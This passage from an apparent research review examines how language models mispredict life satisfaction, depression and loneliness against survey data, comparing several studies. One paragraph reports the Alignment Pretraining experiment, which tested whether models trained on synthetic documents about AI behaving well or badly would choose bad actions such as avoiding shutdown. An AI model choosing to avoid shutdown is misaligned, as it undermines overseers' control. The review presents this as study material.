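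An error can also begin in pretraining and grow during post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the internal components that lead Llama-3.1-8B to agree with a wrong opinion were already present in the base model, but the ten strongest had more than twice the effect after post-training. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), a base model already gave the liberal group's answer to 82 per cent of political questions, and training it towards one side raised its tendency to default to a single side to 93 per cent. If errors about wellbeing behave the same way, they will often come from both the text and post-training, and researchers should measure how much each contributes.

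### Counting statements and changing the text

Researchers can also examine the training text itself, since some developers, including those of the Olmo models, publish it. They could count how often passages about losing a job mention lost income and how often they mention lost purpose, then check whether models trained on more of the first kind put more weight on money. Marks and Vollberg recommend a similar comparison between the emotional content of a training collection and the asymmetry in a model's ratings. The count would have to cover whole statements, because word counts gave results in the wrong direction for American counties. Even a strong correlation would not show that the text caused the model's estimates.

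The strongest test of how text affects a model is to change the text and train again. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) trained three types of model on each of three text collections, all cut to 89 billion tokens. Two collections came largely from the web and the third was medical literature. The models then continued the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people of different ethnic groups. Those trained on FineWeb, one of the web collections, tended to write more positive continuations than Wikipedia's own text, while those trained on medical literature generally wrote more neutral ones. So the tone of a model's writing follows its training text. The study did not test what the models would estimate about the people they described.

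In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They kept nearly all of the text the same, varying only the material about AI systems. In one version, they removed most of this material. In two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved well in one version and badly in the other. The test questions described a situation, such as the chance to avoid being shut down, and offered a good and a bad course of action. Only some of the questions involved situations similar to those in the added documents.

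| Training text | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted after all the models had the same post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, while the model trained with added good examples made it 9 per cent of the time.

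This is strong evidence that a small change in pretraining text can alter a finished model's answers. But adding good examples changed the answers far more than removing text about AI did, and adding bad examples barely changed them. The skew in a model's answers may therefore be much larger or smaller than the skew in its text. The questions were also about how an AI system should act, and estimates of how people's lives go may respond differently, especially where published statistics conflict with personal stories.

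No experiment of this kind on wellbeing appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest is Pataranutaporn and colleagues' test with invented facts, described in the next section. One obstacle is the computing required, since each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. However, they got most of the benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, so a wellbeing study could start from a partly trained model.

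Such a study could add accounts of ordinary days to the model's training data, written by people in one country that the web covers poorly, and add nothing for a similar comparison country. The accounts would have to exclude survey results, because the model could otherwise learn the right answer directly from them. If the model's error in estimating life satisfaction then shrank only for the first country, missing text would have been part of the cause. If its estimates for both countries rose by the same amount, the accounts would only have raised its estimates in general.

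## Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked four language models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people whose answers were already on record. The errors were largest in poorer and less connected countries, and the researchers concluded that unbalanced training text was one of two main causes. Nobody has yet changed a model's training text to see how its estimates of wellbeing respond.

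### From survey answers to prompts

The data came from the World Values Survey, which covered these countries between 2017 and 2022. The researchers drew 1,000 respondents at random from each country. They set aside each person's life satisfaction rating, given on a scale from 1 to 10, and wrote a short profile from up to 46 other answers. These covered subjects such as age, marriage, education, income, work, health, religion, trust in institutions and how much freedom people felt they had over their lives. One profile described a woman in Brazil aged 25 to 34, with a full-time job, good health and a rating of 7 out of 10 for freedom. In the prompt, the researchers then asked how satisfied "this person" was with their life, from 0 to 10.

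The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, all small or mid-sized models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model gave one number per profile, its estimate of that person's life satisfaction. This task differs from answering as the person or giving percentages for a whole population.

For comparison, the researchers fitted two standard statistical models to the answers of 80 per cent of the respondents and tested every method on the other 20 per cent. Ordinary least squares regression weights each characteristic so that the predictions are as close as possible to the real answers. Lasso regression works similarly but drops characteristics that add little to the predictions.

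### The average error

Both regressions had a mean absolute error of 1.37 points. GPT and LLaMA had errors of 1.57, and Gemma had the largest, at 1.80. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), lists the averages and standard deviations behind these errors:

| Source | Average life satisfaction | Standard deviation |
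|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 7.01 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.93 | 1.27 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 6.95 | 1.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.34 | 1.36 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.00 | 1.19 |

Gemma's predictions were a full point too low on average, while GPT's and LLaMA's were almost exactly right, so the four models did not share a tendency to predict too low or too high. The spread of predictions was far too narrow for all four.

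If life satisfaction followed a bell curve, guessing the average for every person would give a mean absolute error of about 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.8 points. With 46 facts about each person, the errors of GPT and LLaMA were about a seventh smaller than that, and those of the regressions were about a quarter smaller. Gemma did no better than guessing the average.

The prompt's scale ran from 0 to 10 and the survey's from 1 to 10, which may have added to the errors. If the survey's scale is stretched evenly to fit the prompt's, a 7 becomes 6.7. A model that used the prompt's scale exactly would then seem 0.3 points too low, which is more than the 0.2 points by which the best models trailed the regressions.

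The regressions also had a large advantage, because they learned from about 51,000 people's answers to the question they had to predict. That advantage can disappear when there is less data to learn from. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked models to predict what people in 125 countries believed about their fellow citizens, specifically what share would give money to fight climate change. Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of 4.6 percentage points, about the same as regressions trained on fewer than 100 countries, although its prompts included the share who were actually willing to give, which helped considerably. The figure of 1.37 is therefore most useful as a guide to how much the profiles reveal about life satisfaction, and the language models extracted noticeably less.

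### Errors about the least satisfied people

All the methods made their largest errors for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, and their smallest for people who gave ratings between 6 and 8. The difference was greater for the language models than for the regressions.

Any method that gives a single best guess will show some of this pattern. Suppose ten people have identical profiles, and nine of them report 8 while one reports 2. The guess that minimises the squared error is their average, 7.4. It is 0.6 points too low for the nine satisfied people and 5.4 points too high for the dissatisfied one, whose profile contains nothing to distinguish them from the others.

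The same reasoning accounts for much of the narrow spread. A regression with an error of 1.37 leaves unexplained variation with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Subtracting variances, its predictions should have a standard deviation of roughly

√(2.28² − 1.7²) ≈ 1.5

The language models' predictions had spreads of 1.07 to 1.36, narrower than good predictions would have, but the shortfall is much smaller than a comparison with the survey's spread of 2.28 suggests. A follow-up by one of the original authors, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026), confirmed that regressions also narrow the spread.

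This makes the errors less damning as evidence about language models, but either method would still miss many of the people in difficulty.

### Income, freedom and education

The researchers ran the same regression on people's real answers and on each model's predictions to find out which factors mattered for life satisfaction in the models' predictions. Each regression estimates how satisfaction differs between people who are alike in every recorded respect except one, such as income.

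All four models gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom. In the survey, satisfaction rose steeply from the second to the tenth step of the income scale, but the models predicted a flatter rise. They overestimated how much unemployment and poor health lower life satisfaction, and how much more satisfied people are if they consider democracy important.

Education shows the clearest contrast. Among people with similar income, health and family circumstances, education has little or no association with life satisfaction, but the models predicted a strong one. The earlier version of the paper made an exception for Claude, which the published version no longer mentions.

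These results reflect errors about what causes wellbeing, or at least about what goes with it. Cautious prediction cannot explain them, because a method that made the best possible guess from each profile would still get the average difference between rich and poor people right. Its errors for individuals would cancel out over thousands of people.

Some of the gap may nevertheless come from the survey. Respondents rated their freedom, relative income and life satisfaction from 1 to 10. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will choose them for all three, which makes freedom and income look more closely tied to satisfaction than they are. A model that gave freedom and income less weight than they have in the survey data could then be partly right. This objection doesn't apply to education or unemployment, which are not ratings.

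### Differences between countries

The researchers also compared country effects, the differences in average satisfaction that remain after accounting for individual characteristics. Relative to the United States, these effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 in the survey. In the models' predictions, they mostly fell between −0.5 and +0.5, and for LLaMA between −0.2 and +0.2.

People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru reported much higher satisfaction than their circumstances would suggest, which agrees with earlier research on Latin America. The models gave these countries effects near or below zero. They also placed Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, which had the lowest effects in the survey, only slightly below average. The profiles named each person's country, but the models made little use of this information.

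Life satisfaction rose more steeply with income in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. All four models predicted nearly the same slope in every country, which was too shallow for the less developed countries and too steep for the more developed ones.

Iraq's place at the bottom is doubtful. Powdthavee found that many Iraqi respondents in the survey have nearly identical values for income and life satisfaction. This looks like a fault in the data, so a model that disagreed with the survey on Iraq may not have been wrong.

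### Invented findings about unicorns and dinosaurs

The second cause the researchers proposed was that models apply a conclusion about one thing to others that only sound similar. For instance, people often write about education as a mark of success, so a model might treat it as a source of satisfaction too.

The researchers tested this with characteristics that nobody could have studied. One series of seven ran from listening to unicorn voices every day to having a dinosaur companion, with steps in between such as hearing messages from mythical beings and keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. The researchers used another AI model to write fake scientific papers in which the first characteristic raised life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations and the last lowered it by the same amount. The papers didn't mention the other five. The researchers put these papers in the prompt, then asked for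 predictions about people with each of the seven characteristics.

Across four such series, the predictions of GPT and Gemma fell smoothly from the first characteristic to the last. LLaMA's fell less steeply and less regularly. Claude's fell slightly but were not statistically distinguishable from its predictions without the papers. When the researchers swapped the findings, so that dinosaurs were good for people and unicorns were bad, the slope reversed. Fake papers on unrelated subjects produced no slope.

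The experiment shows convincingly that three of the models extend a finding to similar-sounding cases, but it is less clear whether they should. The researchers expected a model that reasoned properly to show no effect for the five middle items. But a person who believed that unicorn voices made people happy might reasonably expect messages from mythical beings to help too. The researchers did not give the task to people.

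How models handle papers in a prompt is also only weak evidence of the habits they learn in training. Claude's results offer some support for the connection, since Claude extended the findings least and, according to the earlier version of the paper, was the only model that did not exaggerate the role of education. But Claude underweighted income and freedom like the others, so this mechanism probably doesn't explain every error.

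### One sentence about Sub-Saharan Africa

In the last experiment, the researchers tried to correct Claude's overestimates of life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Claude had predicted that people there were about as satisfied as comparable Americans, or more satisfied, but they reported much lower satisfaction. The researchers added one sentence to the prompt, saying that average life satisfaction in Sub-Saharan Africa tends to be lower than in many other regions. They compared Claude's predictions with and without that sentence for 14,000 people, 1,000 from each of those four countries and ten others.

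With the sentence, Claude's estimates for all four African countries fell significantly below its estimate for the United States. The average error for those four countries shrank substantially, although a gap remained. Errors also changed in five Latin American countries and in the remaining five, which included Canada, Japan and Myanmar. The sentence also changed how much weight Claude gave to individual characteristics.

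Some change in the predictions for other regions makes sense, because a statement that one region has lower life satisfaction than many others also implies something about the others. A change in the weight of individual characteristics is harder to justify, because the statement didn't mention them. Anyone who corrects a model this way would need to check its answers for countries and groups that the correction doesn't mention.

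The error may have arisen because Claude learned too little about life satisfaction in Africa, or because it learned the published averages but failed to apply them to individual profiles. One sentence could help in either case, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. Asking Claude directly for each country's average would help to distinguish them.

### Whether missing text explains the errors

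To link the errors to training text, the researchers estimated how the size of each model's error varied with people's characteristics. They then calculated the error expected in each country from its residents' characteristics and compared it with national statistics. Expected errors were smaller in countries with higher incomes, more internet use and higher human development, and larger in more unequal countries.

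This pattern could arise even if the web covered every country as thoroughly as the United States. If a model makes larger errors about people who are poor or ill, wherever they live, its expected error will be larger in countries with many such people.

A second measure avoids this problem by using only the differences between countries that individual characteristics do not explain. It was related to development and internet use for GPT, Gemma and LLaMA, but hardly at all for Claude. Anthropic presumably trained Claude on a web with the same gaps, so the gaps alone can't produce the relationship. The gaps may still matter, because Claude's errors were larger in the four African countries than in the other ten.

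Internet use is also hard to separate from wealth. When Powdthavee and Geiger compared models' errors with each, internet use accounted for 8 to 24 per cent of the variation between countries and national income for 11 to 27 per cent. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with the World Values Survey in 59 countries and found them more accurate for both wealthier and more technologically advanced populations. The case that missing text explains the errors would be stronger if internet use had predicted accuracy much better than income did.

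The narrow range of the models' predictions is another possible explanation. A model that answered 7 for everyone on Earth would be accurate for countries where the average is near 7 and inaccurate for those where it is 5. Because low averages are more common in poor countries, its errors would be related to poverty and internet use, even though its answers used no information about any country. Gemma's results fit this account well. Its predictions were a point too low overall, and its errors were smallest in Iraq, where reported satisfaction is very low, and largest in Mexico, where it is very high. Gemma's training text is unlikely to have covered Iraq better than Mexico.

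People in poor countries may also be harder to predict by any method. Powdthavee found that life satisfaction varies most among people with the lowest incomes, with a standard deviation about 45 per cent above the average for all income groups. Checking whether the regressions' errors also grew in poorer countries would help test this, but the study's comparisons with national statistics cover only the language models.

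In *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys*, Abeliuk, Gaete and Bro (2025) ran this kind of check for Chile and the United States, using votes and views on abortion instead of wellbeing. They gave four models each person's characteristics and asked how that person had voted for president. Their benchmark was a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees.

| | United States | Chile |
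|---|---|---|
| Votes that the language models predicted correctly | 84–88% | 54–69% |
| Votes that the random forest predicted correctly | 92% | 90% |
| Similarity between the models' overall result and the real one (1 = identical) | 0.83–0.93 | 0.78–0.92 |

The random forest predicted Chilean votes almost as well as American ones, so the language models must have lacked something else, most likely knowledge of Chilean politics. Poverty is an unlikely explanation because Chile is a high-income country where most people are online. However, Abeliuk and colleagues tested the random forest on the same people it had learned from, which overstates how predictable the votes were. The language models were also older than those in the life satisfaction study.

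The last row of the table, which also matters for wellbeing, shows that the gap between the countries nearly disappeared when the models predicted how a whole population voted. For presidential votes, the models predicted roughly how Chile had divided, but not how individual Chileans had voted.

Jian and colleagues provide the best evidence that text makes a difference, because they changed the training text. Further training on material in a particular language made models' simulated answers more accurate for the groups who speak it, although the gains were uneven. Training on human preferences brought no consistent improvement. These results concern values rather than life satisfaction, and the added training came after pretraining. They still make it more plausible that missing text causes some of the errors about life satisfaction, but they don't show how large a share.

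### Results from newer models

In September 2026, Powdthavee repeated the basic exercise with six newer models and 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. The prompts now used the survey's own scale of 1 to 10, and the models answered as the person would instead of estimating the satisfaction of "this person". The first column of figures gives the average standard deviation within income groups, and the second gives the rise in satisfaction for each step up the ten-step income scale.

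| Source | Standard deviation | Rise per income step |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 2.17 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Most of the newer models' predictions still vary much too little. Gemini's come closest to the survey, but this may be because Powdthavee left Gemini on its default setting and switched off step-by-step reasoning for GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen.

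The newer models slightly exaggerate the rise in life satisfaction with income that the older ones flattened, but the two studies measured different things. The 2025 figures compare people who are alike apart from income, while the figures here compare everyone on one income step with everyone on the next, who also tend to have better jobs and more education. A model that gives too little weight to income and too much to education could produce the steeper rise in this table.

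Powdthavee also varied income alone, giving Claude Sonnet 5 the profiles of 2,000 people at each of the ten income positions. Its predictions of life satisfaction rose by 0.15 points per step, or about 1.4 points from the bottom to the top. There is no survey figure to compare this with, because nobody can interview the same person at ten different incomes.

The newer models were good at identifying the groups in which life satisfaction varies most. In the survey, the standard deviation was 25 per cent larger among unemployed people than employed people, and the models' estimates of this difference ranged from 12 to 38 per cent. The models also broadly identified which income groups have the most very dissatisfied people, but their numbers were often wrong. Researchers could use such predictions to decide where to survey more people, but not to estimate how many are very dissatisfied.

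Powdthavee compares countries by how the spread of satisfaction changes with income, not by average satisfaction, so the results don't show whether newer models still compress the country effects. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) give some reason for optimism in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. They asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two other recent models how adults in 40 countries would divide over questions about values, such as religion and national pride. The models' estimates were generally close to each country's latest survey results but lagged by several years, and they captured only part of how much each country had changed.

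That study covered the values of whole populations, which Abeliuk and colleagues had also found easier for models to predict than those of individuals. A recent model might therefore correctly describe Mexicans as unusually satisfied with their lives and still predict an average score from one Mexican's profile. Testing the same model on both national and individual life satisfaction would show whether it lacks the information or fails to use it.

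## Estimating depression and loneliness in a population

Most language models that predicted life satisfaction got the overall average about right but made people too alike. Models' estimates of average depression have been far too high. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, the independent researcher Patrick Keough had four models fill in a depression questionnaire as Americans of many backgrounds. The simulated people scored 6.99 on average, compared with 2.98 for real adults.

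### Simulated depression in 120 groups

The questionnaire was the PHQ-8, which has eight questions, each scored from 0 (not at all) to 3. Totals range from 0 to 24, and a score of 10 or more is usually taken to indicate probable depression.

Keough used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, because anyone generating simulated patients in bulk would probably choose cheap models like these. Combining five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses gave 120 groups. Each model answered 30 times for each group under each of two prompts, for a total of 28,800 answers. One prompt listed the person's details as a clinician might enter them, and the other put them in the first person, as in "I am single". Both came with instructions to simulate a "Standardized Patient" and to base the answers on how likely the symptoms were for that group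 in the US population.

The real scores came from the US national health survey for 2005 to 2018. Half of the simulated people were transgender, but the survey does not identify transgender people, so the comparison covers only the cisgender half.

| Group | Survey average | Simulated average | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | 4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | 3.77 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | 3.92 |
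| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | 3.96 |
| Men | 2.50 | 6.57 | 4.07 |
| Women | 3.44 | 7.41 | 3.97 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | 5.48 |
| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | 3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | 2.75 |

All four models overestimated depression in all nine of these groups. Overall, 18.2 per cent of the simulated people scored 10 or more, compared with 7.5 per cent of real adults.

The distribution of scores was also wrong. In the survey, 77 per cent of adults scored 4 or below and 15 per cent scored between 5 and 9, the range for mild depression. Among the simulated people, 55 per cent scored between 5 and 9. About one in 170 surveyed adults scored 20 or more, which indicates severe depression, but none of the 14,400 simulated cisgender people did.

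Cases are counted by how many scores reach the cut-off, so a model with a more accurate average can still give a less accurate count. DeepSeek's scores were about 4.8 points too high on average and Gemini's about 3.3. But 87 per cent of DeepSeek's scores fell between 5 and 9, just short of the cut-off, so only 9.4 per cent of its simulated people counted as probably depressed, compared with 23.6 per cent of Gemini's. A health service that used DeepSeek to plan for its caseload would have come close to the right number by luck.

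The design partly explains the missing variety. Each group had one fixed description, so nothing in the prompt would lead a model to make one married, middle-income Hispanic man ill and the next one well. Keough therefore treats the averages as the main result and does not claim to have measured how well the models reproduce differences between individuals.

### Differences between racial and income groups

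Subtracting four points from every simulated score would not correct the results, because the models' errors differ between groups. Black adults scored 0.33 points higher than White adults in the survey, but 0.13 points lower in the simulation, on average across the models. They scored about 0.2 points higher than White adults with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, but 0.39 points lower with Gemini and 0.56 points lower with GLM. The gap between Hispanic and White adults was 0.24 points in the survey and about zero (−0.03) in the simulation. Asian adults scored 0.76 points below White adults in the survey and 1.07 points below them in the simulation.

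These racial gaps are small on a 24-point scale, but they matter to anyone who uses simulated patients to check a screening tool for racial bias, because the simulated data would contain almost none of the Black–White or Hispanic–White difference found among real patients. Comparing the gaps is also more reliable than comparing overall averages. If the survey makes everybody look slightly too healthy, that error cancels out when you subtract one group's average from another's.

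The models exaggerated the effect of income instead of shrinking it. Poor adults scored 2.0 points higher than well-off adults in the survey and 4.75 points higher in the simulation. The contrast may arise because post-training makes models less likely to link a named race to illness but not less likely to link poverty to it. Keough did not test this explanation.

The models' estimates for transgender people can't be checked against survey data. A government survey asked about both depression and gender identity in 2022, but no released file contains both sets of answers. The models gave transgender women an average score of 10.1, against 7.4 for cisgender women, but the difference between transgender and cisgender people ranged from 0.8 points in GPT-4o-mini to 6.2 in Gemini.

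### How well the excess survives checks

Because depression rose after 2020, Keough repeated the comparison with the survey's 2021–2023 round, in which the average was 3.97 instead of 2.98. The excess shrank by about a point in every group but remained in all of them. The smallest, for people with high incomes, fell from 2.75 to 1.83. This comparison may still understate the models' excess, because people answered the newer round on a computer and earlier rounds through an interviewer. People admit more to a computer, so part of the rise in the survey may not be a rise in depression.

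The result for poor people needed a larger correction. The prompt described them as earning less than $35,000 a year and having Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. Some people qualify for Medicaid through a disability, so its members are in worse health than other poor people. Real adults who fit both criteria average 5.52, not 4.25, which reduces the excess from 5.48 points to 4.21. The excess then ranges from 2.8 to 4.2 points across all groups, and poor people no longer stand out clearly.

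The comparison with an American internet panel weakens the finding most. The panel's members answered outside any clinical setting, and their average converts to about 6.4 on the PHQ-8, only 0.6 points below the simulated average. People who volunteer for such panels tend to report more depression than the public does, so this is a poor estimate for the whole country, but it shows that the choice of survey can greatly change the size of the excess. The scores are also distributed differently, since 26 per cent of the panel reached the cut-off of 10 (on the nine-item version), compared with 18 per cent of the simulated people.

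### Coherent cases in the wrong population

A clinician reading these simulated patients one at a time would probably not notice a problem. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, requires either low mood or loss of interest for a diagnosis of depression. Keough checked all 9,590 simulated people with a total of 10 or more and counted a case as incoherent if both of those symptoms scored below 2. By this measure, 2.7 per cent of cases were incoherent, compared with 10.4 per cent for random combinations of the same models' answers with each person's total held fixed.

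This kind of check cannot detect errors in the population as a whole. Suppose a model produces 100 people who all have low mood most days and a total score of 12. Each person passes the check, although only seven or eight of 100 real adults would score 10 or higher.

The check is also lenient, because it applies a single arithmetic rule and no clinicians reviewed the cases. GLM-4.7 failed it 6.2 per cent of the time, about as often as random combinations of its own answers would. When a model answered the same prompt twice, the two totals fell into different severity categories about a third of the time and on opposite sides of the cut-off about a fifth of the time.

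A stricter test compares simulated patients with real people who have the same total. *The Average Patient* did this for 17 models, each answering as someone with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression. Among simulated patients with totals from 15 to 24 on the nine-item version, at least 99 per cent reported every one of the first eight symptoms, compared with only about half of real people with the same totals. Real patients often lack at least one symptom. For example, one sleeps badly but eats normally, and another feels worthless but can concentrate. The individual simulated cases are therefore slightly wrong as well, but the error is visible only when many of them are compared with real answers.

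The models also overshot the severity given in their instructions. Their median totals for mild, moderate and moderately severe depression were 12, 17 and 21, each above the questionnaire's range for that label. Mild depression, for example, is a score of 5 to 9.

Newer models will not necessarily do better. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 47 models on a Lithuanian survey of attitudes to work. In five of ten product lines, the newest release matched the human answers less closely than an earlier release did. The survey did not measure distress, so this is only indirect evidence.

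### Loneliness among the young and the old

Many people associate loneliness with old age, but surveys often find more of it among the young. Loneliness is therefore a good test of whether a model reproduces the common belief or the survey results. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, compared three models with the 2022 EU Loneliness Survey in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden.

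The survey asked how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Each answer scores from 1 (hardly ever or never) to 3 (often), so totals run from 3 to 9. In all four countries, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier on average (5.05 to 5.38) than those aged 65 or over (3.95 to 4.27). Younger adults were also lonelier in every country in a second, less representative sample from the same survey, though the gap in France was half as large as in the first sample.

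The models were Mistral Small 4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. In one task they answered as a respondent, given only the country, the age group and the date. In another they estimated what share of the age group would have each total score from 3 to 9. Li and colleagues used three wordings of each prompt and ran each wording 50 times. The table gives the average for older people minus the average for younger people, so a negative number means younger people are lonelier.

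| Source | France | Italy | Poland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.00 | −0.89 | −1.10 | −1.30 |
| Mistral, playing respondents | +0.93 | +1.23 | +1.37 | +0.03 |
| Mistral, estimating shares | −0.08 | +0.05 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Terra, playing respondents | −0.23 | +0.65 | +0.39 | −0.47 |
| Terra, estimating shares | −0.95 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.69 |
| DeepSeek, playing respondents | −0.93 | −0.86 | −0.63 | −0.74 |
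| DeepSeek, estimating shares | −0.37 | −0.31 | −0.41 | −0.23 |

When the models simulated respondents, Mistral's older adults were clearly lonelier than its young adults in three countries, and Terra's were in two. The reversal appeared with all three wordings in each of those five cases. Most of the error was in the scores for older people. Mistral's simulated older adults in France, Italy and Poland averaged between 6.0 and 6.3, about two points too high, while both models' averages for the young were within about half a point of the survey's.

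DeepSeek ranked the age groups correctly everywhere but underestimated everyone's loneliness. In France, it gave young people a loneliness score of 4.34 instead of 5.05 and older people 3.40 instead of 4.06. Both scores are about 0.7 points too low, so the gap between them is nearly correct. An evaluator who checked only the gap would have judged DeepSeek accurate, even though it portrayed older French people as hardly ever lonely.

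Some of these numbers are uncertain. Terra's gap for Sweden ran from −1.70 to +0.90 depending on the wording, so its average of −0.47 means little. In a small extra test on France, listing the answer options in reverse order turned Terra's gap from positive to negative. DeepSeek gave unusable replies in 6 to 9 of its 50 runs for older people under one wording. Several of those replies contained low scores, so discarding them may have affected its averages. Mistral's reversal in France, Italy and Poland is the most reliable result.

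Estimating shares brought Mistral and Terra closer to the real age gap in every country. It made DeepSeek's age gap less accurate but its averages for the two groups more accurate.

### Where models find too little distress

Several results, including DeepSeek's loneliness scores, suggest that models don't always exaggerate misery. When Li and colleagues asked three models for a statistic on young adults' loneliness in each of four countries, all 12 direct estimates were below the survey average, by between 0.1 and 1.0 points.

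*The Average Patient* found that models reported suicidal thoughts too often or too rarely, depending on how the patient was described to them. Among real people with totals from 15 to 24, 42 per cent report at least some thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. Models given only a one-line description of a depressed person reported such thoughts in 84 to 100 per cent of cases. When the same models played clients from a set of counselling intake forms, the figure was between 0 and 20 per cent. Counsellors trained with the second kind of patient would get too little practice in asking about suicidal thoughts, which they must learn to do.

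The models' simulated respondents also underreported symptoms that do not fit the usual picture of a condition. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, 21 per cent of them reported fainting spells, compared with 76 per cent of real people with the same total scores.

Drinking is another exception. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, had four OpenAI models answer health questionnaires as a random member of the public. When each question came in a separate prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini averaged 3.0 and 2.5 on a test for harmful drinking, a little below the 3.8 of a large human sample. On the nine-item depression questionnaire, given the same way, they averaged 13.5 and 17.5, while the public averages about 3. The other two models, o1 and o1-mini, overestimated both drinking and depression.

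O'Malley also showed the models each questionnaire in full. Average depression scores then fell sharply, to between 5.6 and 11.2, but were still too high. O'Malley favours the explanation that models, as people often do, give answers that look better when they can recognise a health assessment. The longer prompt could also have changed the answers in some other way, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

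### Clinical framing and role-play

Keough's instructions mentioned a patient, and patients are more depressed than the public, which could explain part of the overestimate. Keough estimated that Americans attending primary care average between 4.6 and 5.6 on the PHQ-8, though this estimate rests on partial figures from one older paper and could be off. The simulated average of 6.99 is still 1.4 to 2.4 points higher. So even a model that reasonably took its task to be simulating clinic patients would have overestimated their depression, though by about half as much as it did the public's.

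Comparing Keough's two prompts reveals little about the effect of a clinical setting. The clinician's version raised scores by 0.32 points compared with the first-person version, but both included the same instructions about a patient. O'Malley's study is more informative because its prompt mentioned only a member of the public, and depression scores were still two to four times the real average when the whole questionnaire was shown. But a depression questionnaire is itself a clinical document, so no study that uses one can remove the clinical setting completely.

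Clinical framing cannot explain the results on loneliness, since the prompts there mentioned only a survey.

People can evidently pretend to be ill without claiming every symptom to be convincing, so role-playing alone does not explain why the models so rarely answer "not at all". *The Average Patient* compares students who had to fake the effects of an injury to get money off their tuition fees with students who really had been injured. For equal totals, the fakers answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as the injured students, a difference small enough to be chance. For all 17 models playing an injured student, the figure was below 0.4. The study had only 39 fakers, but the difference between them and the models is large.

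For loneliness, the comparison between the two tasks suggests that role-play makes some models less accurate. Terra's direct estimates for France and Italy were within 0.05 points of the true age gap, but when it answered as a respondent, it got the gap badly wrong and, in Italy, reversed it. However, the tasks also differed in format, with three answers in one and seven probabilities in the other, and Li and colleagues point out that their design can't separate the effect of the format from that of role-play.

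### Middle answers and the image of lonely old age

The excess depression could also arise because models tend to choose answers near the middle of any scale, regardless of what they have read about misery. An excess of four points over eight questions is only half a point per question. Most people answer "not at all" to most of the questions, so a model with this tendency will make a healthy population look mildly depressed. In Keough's data, real people chose the lowest answer 75 per cent of the time and the models 34 per cent. The models also chose the highest answer less often than people did, which fits this tendency and would help explain the missing severe cases.

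O'Malley's results partly fit this account. When given one depression question at a time, the models gave answers that averaged between 1.5 and 1.9, at or just above the midpoint of 1.5. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered the drinking questions near the bottom of the scale.

A pull towards the middle of the loneliness scale cannot explain why Mistral's older respondents came out lonelier than its young ones. The scale's midpoint is 6, and real people in both age groups average less than that. Moving everyone part of the way towards 6 would narrow the gap, but older people would still have the lower average.

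As a control, Li and colleagues ran the same prompt without an age. In all four countries, Mistral's average loneliness score then fell between the real averages for young and old people, or very close to that range. Mistral therefore did not generally overestimate loneliness. Adding "You are aged 65 or older" pushed its scores up, and in France it doubled Mistral's average error for the two age groups, from 0.50 to 1.00.

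A stereotype of lonely old age could produce this error. Li and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because the control shows that mentioning age causes the error but doesn't show what the model associates with age. They suggest trying other ways of describing the same age. If "born in 1950" and "a pensioner" gave different results, the wording would matter as well as the age. An explanation based on a stereotype in the training text would also have to account for DeepSeek, which underestimated older people's loneliness when given the same sentence.

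### Distress in the training text

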